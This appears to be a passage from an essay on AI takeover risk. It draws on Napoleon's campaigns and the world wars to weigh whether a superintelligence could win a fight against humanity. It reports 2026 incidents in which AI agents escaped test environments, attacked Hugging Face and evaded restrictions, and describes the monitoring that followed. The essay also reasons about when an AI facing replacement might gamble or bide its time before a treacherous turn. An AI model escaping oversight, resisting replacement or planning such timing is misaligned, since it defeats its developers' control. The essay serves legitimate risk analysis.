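These values are invented, but they illustrate how friction could protect people without defeating an AI in a fight, because an AI that expected enough to go wrong might never start one. People could also make the alternative to fighting more attractive. The bottom row is worrying because an AI that expected its developers to replace it, and saw little value in its remaining work, might accept very poor odds.

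In the classic arguments, the AI could win very easily and in many different ways. It could therefore ignore the consequences of failure, and could probably find a route that avoided anything it was reluctant to do. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence might plausibly reach that position, especially if AI improved very fast, but that people may well be able to prevent it.

The framework also assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well. An AI that overestimated them might attack too early, which would still be dangerous but probably better for humanity than a well-timed attack.

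### What people did after the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how people respond when they catch AIs breaking out of their limits, though it wasn't a bid for power. People were slow to respond at first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

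OpenAI then made large changes, which it described in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored many more of them. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

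On 20 September, another agent got round its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run and again paused work on its newest models. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

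The improvement from days to minutes is good evidence for the optimists' claim that early moves help the defenders, but it compares only two incidents, and OpenAI considered the September one less serious. The September agent escaped even though its training penalised such behaviour, but monitoring detected the escape.

Governments have moved more slowly. California wants a court to order changes and impose penalties, and complains that OpenAI has refused to detail all the incidents it knows about. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the law exempts research, and legal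 experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

None of this gives a value for q. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those are only the cases someone noticed, and nobody knows how many others there were. Anthropic found three escapes of its own by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, and 北京商报 reports that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. This suggests that outsiders may easily miss an intrusion, but also that a probe can stay risky for months after it ends, because someone may still read the records.

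The agents caught so far may also be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. They took obvious risks to do well on tests, whereas an AI waiting to make a treacherous turn would avoid them. By getting caught, careless AIs may make things harder for a patient one that comes later. But most of the new defences target AIs that break out of test environments, and they might do little against one that people had deliberately put in charge of a company or an army. The Germans made a similar mistake after the Dieppe raid, when they prepared for another attack like it.

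People could also get used to the incidents, like the parents in Schelling's story. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. Developers can guard against getting used to incidents by committing in stages too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. This would give them regular occasions to stop, provided someone was willing to stop a valuable project over an unclear warning.

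## How each side reads Napoleon

Napoleon Bonaparte preferred to force a decisive battle early and then dictate the peace, rather than commit in stages. This worked for most of twenty years before he lost his empire. Pessimists cite his victories to show how much an exceptional mind can achieve despite friction. Optimists reply that he eventually lost because of friction.

### From Italy to Waterloo

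In 1796, aged 26, Napoleon took command of a French army on the Italian border. Within about a year he had beaten one Austrian army after another and marched into Austria. In 1805 he took the troops he had gathered to invade England, marched them to the Danube instead, and surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm. That December he beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. The next year he crushed the Prussians at Jena, and in the peace that followed Prussia lost about half its territory.

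Things started to go wrong for Napoleon in 1808, when he gave the Spanish throne to his brother Joseph. French troops then spent six years in Spain and Portugal fighting guerrillas and three regular armies. In 1812 he invaded Russia. Clausewitz writes that 600,000 men crossed the border river and 50,000 came back. Many of the losses came long before the winter retreat. *Butcher's Bills* (Hickman, 2023) notes that a division from Württemberg shrank from 16,000 men to 1,456 by early September, and that Napoleon had only 95,000 men with him when he occupied Moscow.

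Napoleon raised a new army of 400,000 and beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May 1813, at Lützen and Bautzen. But he had lost hundreds of thousands of horses in Russia. Sked, in *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, thinks Napoleon would surely have routed his enemies with enough cavalry. Instead he agreed to an armistice, Austria joined the other side, and the allies beat him at Leipzig in October. He abdicated in April 1814, returned from exile the following year, and lost at Waterloo. Sked calls Waterloo a postscript, because the allies had mobilised another 600,000 men who would soon have crushed him even if he had won.

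### What Clausewitz meant by genius

Clausewitz knew Napoleon's methods from fighting against him. Bassford, in *Clausewitz and His Works*, recounts that the French captured Clausewitz two weeks after Prussia's defeat at Jena, and that in 1812 he left the Prussian army to fight for Russia. Clausewitz still ranked Napoleon among the greatest generals.

In Book I, chapter 3 of *On War*, Clausewitz describes military genius as a harmonious combination of abilities. He estimates that three-quarters of the facts on which a commander must act are more or less hidden. The commander therefore needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly see a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. He also needs resolution, the courage to act on that glimpse despite his doubts, and enough force of will to keep exhausted and frightened troops going. On this account, genius helps a commander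 get through friction but doesn't remove it.

A superintelligence would presumably have plenty of *coup d'œil*. It is less clear that it would have resolution, since Clausewitz observes that the cleverest people often lack it. It might not need force of will to keep its own copies working, but it would need some substitute for that will if its human helpers lost their nerve.

Clausewitz offers two tests of genius, and they favour different sides of the argument about AI. The first is that "it is the average result which indicates the existence of military genius", since anyone can get lucky once. Napoleon passes this test easily. The second is that the commander of a whole war must also be a statesman. Charles XII of Sweden was famous for winning battles, but Clausewitz does not consider him a genius because he could not make his victories serve a higher purpose. Napoleon's later career looks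 much less impressive by that standard.

### Plans that always broke down

In *Blundering to Glory*, the historian Owen Connelly (2006) doubts that Napoleon was a great planner. He portrays him as a "scrambler" whose every plan broke down or had to change in the field. Napoleon got into desperate situations and improvised his way out, covering his own mistakes and exploiting the enemy's.

This probably understates his preparation. *The Strategies of the Napoleonic Wars* (Duyvesteyn and Heuser, 2025) describes the hours he spent studying the ground and working out where the enemy was likely to be, notably before Ulm. But a general can prepare carefully and still have to abandon the plan, and good preparation may make it easier to improvise.

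If Connelly is even partly right, Napoleon is a useful example for the pessimists. He suffered as much friction as anyone and won because he corrected course faster than his opponents, and pessimists expect an AI to be even better at this. Optimists can answer that improvising works only while resources last. In Italy, Napoleon could recover from a blunder within days, but after Russia he could not replace his horses in time for the next campaign.

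### The wager on Moscow

Clausewitz rejects the common view that Napoleon failed in Russia because he advanced too far and too fast. He argues that no European army could conquer and hold a country as large as Russia, which could be beaten only through its own weakness and internal divisions. Napoleon's one chance was to take Moscow quickly and hope that the shock would make the government ask for peace. His army was what Clausewitz calls "the stake in the game", and the attempt failed because the government stayed firm and the people stayed loyal.

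Clausewitz does fault Napoleon for starting too late in the year, wasting lives in his attacks, neglecting his supplies and line of retreat, and staying too long in Moscow. He thinks that without these mistakes Napoleon might have brought back 250,000 men instead of 50,000, but would still have lost the campaign. By his account, then, better execution, where we would most expect a superintelligence to excel, would not have changed the result.

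The success of Napoleon's invasion of Russia depended on whether Tsar Alexander would give in, and Napoleon could find that out only by marching to Moscow. A better judge of people might have guessed the answer and decided not to invade. Duyvesteyn and Heuser think he could have known better, since he invaded against his ministers' advice. They call the invasion an act of vengeance. Clausewitz allows that invading may have been a mistake, but warns against calling a plan absurd merely because it failed. He writes that if Napoleon had stopped in Lithuania, the same critics would have blamed him for losing his nerve.

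### Had his luck run out?

There are four common explanations of Napoleon's fall:

1. His luck ran out.
2. His enemies learned from him and copied his methods.
3. He could not command everywhere at once.
4. His political aims went beyond what any army could achieve.

Luck could explain much of famous generals' success. Suppose 1,000 generals each fight ten battles with even odds. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten, so we should expect about one to do it without any special skill. He would look like a genius if historians wrote only about him.

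Napoleon won so many battles that luck is an unlikely explanation. Arsht (2017), in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, ranked almost every general in history using baseball's wins above replacement statistic. Arsht took thousands of battles from Wikipedia, estimated each side's chances from the sizes of the armies, and gave generals credit for winning more often than an average commander would have with the same numbers. Napoleon came first, with more than twice the score of Julius Caesar in second. He had won 38 of the 43 battles listed for him. The chance of winning at least 38 of 43 even battles is about one in eight million, so luck alone would be very unlikely to produce such a record even if several thousand generals had each fought that many.

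The ranking is less reliable than its title suggests. Scores add up across battles, which favours generals who fought often, and most of the generals fought only one or two battles on the list. The scores also don't separate a general's skill from the effects of good troops, good ground and able subordinates. Nor do they reflect what each battle was for, so Waterloo lowers Napoleon's score no more than any other defeat at similar odds, and losing the war doesn't lower it at all.

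Hickman's study avoids some of these problems. It covers 945 engagements between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, including small ones, and allows for relative numbers, the number of national armies involved, and whether the fighting was in Russia or in Spain and Portugal. Napoleon's command multiplied the odds of a better result for France by about five, which would turn an even chance of victory into roughly 83%. A general with an 83% chance in every battle would win at least 38 out of 43 about a quarter of the time, so explaining his record requires a large advantage but not a miraculous one. Some of that advantage may have come from the quality of the troops he led in person. Hickman's model explains only about 6% of the variation in results, which leaves much to chance and unrecorded factors.

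Napoleon's luck in battle doesn't seem to have run out before his fall. He was still winning battles in 1813 and lost only Leipzig in that year's campaign, according to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*. Luck better explains the outcome of his larger gambles. A ruler who repeatedly stakes his throne on a 90% chance is more likely than not to lose it by the seventh attempt. Napoleon could have stopped in 1814, when the allies offered him a settlement, but he chose to fight on. An AI that kept gambling like this would run the same risk, unless one success made it secure.

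### Enemies who learned

By 1808 most European armies had light infantry, usually organised much like France's. Prussia opened its officer corps to talent, abolished serfdom, and in 1813 introduced conscription. Messman (2020), in *The Austrian Army in the War of the Sixth Coalition*, finds that Austria also changed a great deal after its defeat in 1809, including by adopting more flexible tactics. The peace terms limited the size of its army, so it relied on reservists and militia to expand quickly when war came.

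The allies' field armies in August 1813 had about 512,000 men to Napoleon's 443,000. This lead was modest, and earlier coalitions had wasted bigger ones, so better organisation probably mattered too. But the allies took a long time to learn. Austria first faced Napoleon in 1796 and lost four wars to France before it was on the winning side.

Napoleon's enemies could go on learning because he never destroyed them. He took territory and money from the states he defeated but usually left their rulers in place, with armies they could rebuild. Optimists can reasonably expect people to learn from a failed or partial AI takeover in the same way. Pessimists doubt that a superintelligence would give people seventeen years, or leave them with the means to use what they had learned. People might also be unable to copy methods that depend on thinking a thousand times faster than they do, as Prussian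 officers could copy the way the French organised an army. The closest they could come would be to use their own AI systems, if they had any they could trust.

### Avoiding the emperor

The allies' best idea in 1813 was to stay away from Napoleon. During the summer armistice, Tsar Alexander, the King of Prussia and the Crown Prince of Sweden met at Trachenberg in Silesia. The Crown Prince, Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, had been one of Napoleon's marshals. On 12 July they agreed on a fairly aggressive plan. Three allied armies would advance against the enemy's army rather than a city or fortress, and any force on Napoleon's flank would attack his supply lines.

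The Austrians had not yet joined the war and were less willing to risk a battle with Napoleon. They insisted that all three armies avoid fighting him. If he came after one army in person, it would retreat while the other two advanced. Russia and Prussia accepted this plan on 19 July.

Fighting resumed in August and soon tested the plan. The allies beat Marshal Oudinot at Grossbeeren on 23 August, Marshal Macdonald on the Katzbach river on the 26th, and General Vandamme at Kulm on the 29th and 30th. Meanwhile, the largest allied army attacked Dresden, and Napoleon arrived to defend it. The allies lost about 38,000 men there in two days and the French about 10,000. Of these four battles, the allies lost only Dresden, the one where Napoleon was present. Four battles on different ground are a small sample, but they are closer to a controlled comparison than historians usually get.

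The plan was only partly responsible for the final victory. History of War notes that the allies largely abandoned it before Leipzig, where the Prussian general Blücher had pressed them to unite their armies and fight. But by then it had frustrated nearly everything Napoleon tried. Later historians on the German General Staff still dismissed the revised version as old-fashioned, according to Messman.

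Messman argues that Napoleon was the last ruler to successfully run diplomacy, administration and the army himself, and that the huge scale of the final campaigns exposed his limits. Austria divided the same work among specialists. Metternich set the political aims, Radetzky planned the operations, and Schwarzenberg, who understood both fields, held the command and connected the two. Napoleon's subordinates could sometimes win without him, though they did not do so often enough in 1813. On the day of Jena, for example, Marshal Davout beat a much larger Prussian force a few miles away at Auerstädt.

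Pessimists say an AI would not have this weakness, because it could put a copy of itself in charge of every army. If Napoleon had commanded everywhere at once, all three allied armies would have had to retreat under the revised plan. This is a strong point about command, though copies have coordination problems of their own.

Optimists draw the broader lesson from Trachenberg that weaker minds can beat a genius by choosing where to fight. Even an AI with equally good commanders everywhere would depend on helpers and power supplies, and people could attack those instead of competing with it at persuasion or hacking. They would need to know what the AI depended on. The allies knew Napoleon's weaknesses well after years of losing to him, and Bernadotte had served under him. The allies also had room to retreat, which people fighting an AI might lack.

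### Victories without peace

Napoleon fought over sixty battles and won the great majority, but Duyvesteyn and Heuser conclude that he never won the peace. He wanted to dominate a continent whose states each had reasons to resist, and six coalitions formed against him after 1799. Spain is the clearest example. Hickman finds that, other things being equal, the French did better in engagements in Spain and Portugal than elsewhere. The war there still drained their army for years, and winning more of those engagements would have done little to make Spaniards accept a French king.

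Napoleon could not ignore what conquered people wanted, because he needed their taxes, horses and recruits. When he looked weak after his defeat in Russia, most of his allies deserted him. An AI that relied on human workers and soldiers would have the same problem, but one served entirely by machines might not. An AI might also have a narrower aim than Napoleon, such as holding a few power stations and chip factories, which would be much easier than governing Europe.

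Napoleon's ambition seems the most important of the four explanations, though the others are connected to it. It led him to invade Russia, where he lost the horses he needed to finish off the Russians and Prussians in May 1813. Their survival gave Austria time to join them, and the allies then used what they had learned about him and his marshals. With smaller ambitions, he might never have had to be in several places at once.

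### Twenty years or the final defeat

Napoleon's years of success are better evidence about skill than his fall, because they contain dozens of separate tests against several enemies, while the fall was more or less a single chain of events. Those years show that an exceptional commander can win far more often than chance would predict, even when his plans keep breaking down.

But a takeover has to end in lasting control, and Napoleon's defeat is better evidence about that. He had a large empire, a loyal army and a big advantage in battle, but he could not turn them into a lasting settlement. This is only partly reassuring, because he seized power in France in a coup in 1799 and kept it for more than fourteen years, and millions died in the wars of that time.

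Napoleon's enemies were about as intelligent as he was, which is a problem for both readings. Metternich and Radetzky could study what he had done, understand why it had worked, and plan around it. People might not understand how a superintelligence had beaten them, so the learning that optimists rely on might never begin. Pessimists can argue that if a gap within the human range gave Napoleon odds of five to one, a far larger gap should give better odds. That is plausible for battles, but Napoleon's advantage in battle did little to make Alexander ask for peace, and we can't tell from his career whether a much greater mind would have found something that did.

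## How each side reads Germany and Japan in the world wars

Germany and Japan also won many battles and then lost their wars. In 1940 Germany took six weeks to beat France, which had one of the strongest armies in Europe. Japan overran most of South-East Asia within six months of attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By September 1945 both had surrendered. Unlike many of Napoleon's victories, theirs didn't depend on one man, so they are better evidence about whether an organisation that excels at fighting will also win its wars.

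### Battles, campaigns and wars

Military writers distinguish three levels of war. Tactics is the art of winning battles. Operational art is the art of winning campaigns, which are linked battles in one region with one military objective. Strategy is the art of winning the war, which requires matching a country's political aims to its means. Jeffrey Record, a military historian, uses this distinction in the US Army War College's *Parameters* (1986) to explain how an excellent German army lost both world wars. He argues that Germany's aims kept exceeding what its forces could achieve.

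Several German decisions gave the army or navy an immediate advantage but added a powerful enemy. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium to get around the French army, which brought Britain into the war. Germany could not attack Britain directly, and the British navy could cut off Germany's trade by sea. In early 1917 Germany let its submarines sink neutral ships without warning, and the United States joined the war that April. In December 1941, already at war with Britain and the Soviet Union, Hitler declared war on the United States.

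*Strategy* (Gray, 2012) quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who thinks countries can correct mistakes in operations and tactics, but that "political and strategic mistakes live forever". "Forever" is too strong, but such mistakes are harder to correct. An army can drop a bad tactic within weeks, whereas Germany could not take back its declaration of war.

### How good the German army was

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure the German army's skill. He found that German ground soldiers consistently inflicted casualties on British and American troops at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered them, whether they were attacking or defending, and whether they won or lost. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) quotes the passage.

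Dupuy compares the result of a battle with the result he would expect from each side's numbers, weapons and positions. He explains part of this method in the Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018). He attributes the difference between the two results to troop quality, so any factor he left out or weighted wrongly also counts as quality. John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, objected that Dupuy's sample matched too many of Germany's best divisions against ordinary American ones.

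Even if Dupuy was right, a larger army can easily offset a 50% advantage in effectiveness. In a simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it, so a force's strength is its effectiveness per man multiplied by the square of its numbers. Matching a 50% advantage therefore takes only 22% more men, because 1.22² is about 1.5, and matching a hundredfold advantage takes ten times as many men. Real battles fit the model only loosely, but it helps to explain why good soldiers could not save Germany from a larger coalition. Pessimists can use the same model to argue that an AI could gain strength by copying itself, though only copies that controlled something able to fight would count.

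Dupuy also tried to measure friction, for which Watts found no common scale. A company of 200 soldiers in intense combat can have a casualty rate 70 times that of an army group of 100,000. The company has about seven times as large a share of its men exposed to fire, which leaves a factor of ten unexplained. Dupuy attributed this factor to friction, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*. He thought friction builds up as small units combine into large ones, and that better armies manage it better. Attributing the whole factor to friction is a guess, because an army group also has many units that are not fighting hard on a given day. But if he was even roughly right, a large force loses much of the skill of its units.

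### Four campaigns

By early 1918 Russia had left the war, and Germany could move troops west before the Americans arrived in strength. On 21 March it attacked the British with a short, intense bombardment, followed by small groups of storm troops who went round strongpoints instead of assaulting them. They advanced up to 40 miles, farther than either side had managed in the west since 1914. But General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the offensive and the four that followed, had no clear idea how a breakthrough would end the war. He reportedly said the army would punch a hole and see what happened. By the summer Germany had lost hundreds of thousands of men it could not replace, and the Americans were landing about 250,000 a month. The Allies counterattacked, and Germany signed an armistice in November.

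The attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but the deception behind it was a gamble. Weisiger argues that if French and British commanders had seen through it sooner and turned their forces in the Low Countries back towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers.

Much of that risk, however, came from not knowing how fast the French command would react. Someone who had studied how French headquarters passed on orders could have estimated this better. Better inference can therefore show which gambles are worth taking, even if Weisiger is right that it can't make them safe. It also could not have made Britain, which fought on, accept the result.

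In June 1941 about three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa. On 3 July Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the campaign within two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Germans later captured hundreds of thousands of men around Kiev, but the Soviet Union kept raising new armies and drove them back from Moscow in December.

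Japan's run of victories ended at Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, in June 1942. Its main striking force had four large carriers with 229 aircraft. American codebreakers had worked out the target and predicted the date, 4 June, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, and American carriers were waiting. Japan lost all four carriers and the Americans lost one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* also blames poor reconnaissance and a plan so complex that much of the Japanese fleet never got to fight. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, refused to consider that the enemy might know his plan.

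These were different kinds of failure. Ludendorff had no workable way to turn a breakthrough into peace, and Halder badly underestimated his enemy. The fog of war and an overcomplicated plan contributed heavily to Japan's defeat at Midway. But Japan's larger mistake was to fight the United States at all, and some of its own experts had predicted that it would lose.

### The mock cabinet of 1941

Japan's government set up the Total War Research Institute in October 1940. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a history of Japan's path to war, notes that the institute did research and did not advise the government. In the summer of 1941, its members formed a mock cabinet and simulated the coming months.

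Part of the record survives in English as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*. It refers to countries by letters, but most are easy to guess. The mock cabinet invaded what is evidently the Dutch East Indies in November and went to war with the United States in December. By March it was dealing with air raids that had burned down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. By July 1942 it could not agree whether to fight the Soviet Union too, because the military wanted more supplies than the country could provide.

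In late August the institute concluded that Japan would lose a war with the United States. The army's own intelligence staff made similar estimates, according to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026). The Akimaru Agency, a research group at the army ministry, also predicted defeat, as Prime Minister Ishiba recalled in his October 2025 statement, *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan).

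According to the writer Naoki Inose, who later interviewed members of the mock cabinet, the army minister, Tojo Hideki, told them that real wars don't go according to plan, and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without expecting to. Tojo was appealing to friction, and there was some logic in this, because a side that will lose if everything goes as expected has reason to hope for surprises. Optimists hope friction would offer humanity such surprises too.

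*Planning for War* (Smethurst, 2020) argues that Japan's elite staff officers knew they could not win. The American economy was nearly five times the size of Japan's in the mid-1930s, and Japan's ships and aircraft ran largely on American oil. Smethurst suspects that the officers went along partly because they wanted promotion and had faith in Japanese courage. Opponents also kept quiet out of fear. Young officers and nationalists murdered three of the five men who served as prime minister between 1930 and 1936.

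The structure of Japan's government made it hard to act on bad news. Alvin Coox's chapter on Japan in *On The Effectiveness Of Military Institutions*, edited by Millett and Murray, describes an army and navy that schemed against each other for money and materials with almost no public scrutiny. A single dissenting minister could stop the cabinet from deciding anything. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that leaders therefore wrote policies that contained both sides of an argument. In July 1941 they adopted one stating that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States. Moriyama thinks this was a bluff to win over their own foreign minister. Later that month Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, and the Americans responded with what amounted to an oil embargo.

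### Nine hits or three

A Japanese war game before Midway is often cited as another case of leaders ignoring a correct warning. In the popular version of the story, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the American commander later did, but the umpire ruled his moves impossible and returned the sunken Japanese ships to play.

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives a more careful account. In the game, held aboard the battleship Yamato in early May 1942, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice gave them nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three. This saved the Akagi, and the Kaga reappeared in a later game about the next operation.

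The only witness to describe this was the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, and historians have found several false claims in his accounts of the war. Ugaki's ruling was also reasonable. In the real battle, high-altitude bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and all of them missed, while dive bombers did the damage. The dice roll had correctly indicated that the carriers were in danger, but from the wrong kind of bomber, so the story is weak evidence that Japan's leaders refused a correct inference. If Fuchida was right that Ugaki kept intervening to protect the plan, though, the navy wasted a good chance to find the plan's faults. The record of the mock cabinet is much better evidence that leaders refused a correct inference.

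### Why fight a war you expect to lose?

Some of Japan's leaders understood the odds. Admiral Nagano Osami, head of the navy's general staff, is said to have argued that Japan faced ruin if it didn't fight and might face ruin if it did. Tojo reportedly told the prime minister that a man must sometimes close his eyes and leap from the high platform of Kiyomizu Temple in Kyoto.

In a summary in *Abstracts*, a collection from a Japanese naval journal (Kobayashi, Tsuboya and Miura, 2025), Kobayashi uses prospect theory to explain Japan's decision to go to war. The theory is a psychological account of how people choose under risk, and it holds that people who feel they are losing often take gambles they would otherwise refuse. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China, and the Japanese army could not accept that loss. Kobayashi calls the decision "inevitable" from this point of view, which seems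 too strong, since a different group of leaders might have accepted the loss.

Suppose someone must choose between a certain loss of 90 and a gamble that loses 100 if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. With a 5% chance of success, the gamble loses 95 on average, so taking it is a tempting mistake. With a 20% chance, it loses only 80 on average, and someone calculating calmly would take it even though it fails four times out of five. A superintelligence might avoid the first gamble and still take the second. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI that expected its developers to replace it might accept poor odds for the same reason.

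### Skill that stays at its own level

Optimists conclude from these wars that excellence at one level of war doesn't carry over to the next. One reason may be that an army gets practice by fighting many small battles in a year and soon seeing the results, while a country may fight only one world war in a generation. An AI planning its first takeover would also lack practice.

They add that brilliant early victories tempt an actor into wars it can't finish. The political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued that weaker states go to war when they find a clever plan for a quick victory, and that Germany did so in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, find this argument useful but incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state would choose a costly war over peace. Still, beating France in six weeks surely made it easier for German leaders to believe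 they could beat the Soviet Union in one summer.

Pessimists can answer that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at strategy too. The German army excelled only in a narrow area, and nobody should expect a far more general mind to have the same gap. This is a good argument about superintelligence, but a weaker one about the systems that may come before it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves impressively to fool an examiner that didn't exist. An AI could likewise be superb at hacking and poor at judging how governments would respond.

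### A war it would decline

Pessimists argue that pride, rivalry and miscalculation ruined Germany and Japan, and that a superintelligence would make none of these errors. In their view, it would count the Soviet divisions more carefully and have no army and navy competing for steel. Some of this is plausible, but Halder miscounted the divisions partly because he lacked information about Soviet reserves, and more modesty would not have given him that information.

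Pessimists also expect a superintelligence to avoid any war it was likely to lose, and it might look for a way to get what it wanted without provoking one. Warrior Maven's *World War II History Revisited How Japan Could Have Defeated America* argues that no masterstroke could have defeated the United States, and that Japan would have done better not to enrage Americans by attacking Hawaii. An AI that reasoned like this would not begin with a spectacular attack.

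This reading supports an important part of the optimists' case, because an AI that declined any war it expected to lose would have to wait while it was weak, which would give people time. Whether that time helps them depends on which side grows stronger in the meantime. Ludendorff attacked because American troops were on their way, and Japan attacked while it still had oil. If people spent the time handing over factories and weapons, the AI would gain by waiting. If they tightened their control instead, it might see its chances shrinking and attack early, as Japan did. An early attack would be more likely to fail, but people would need to be ready for it before they began tightening control.
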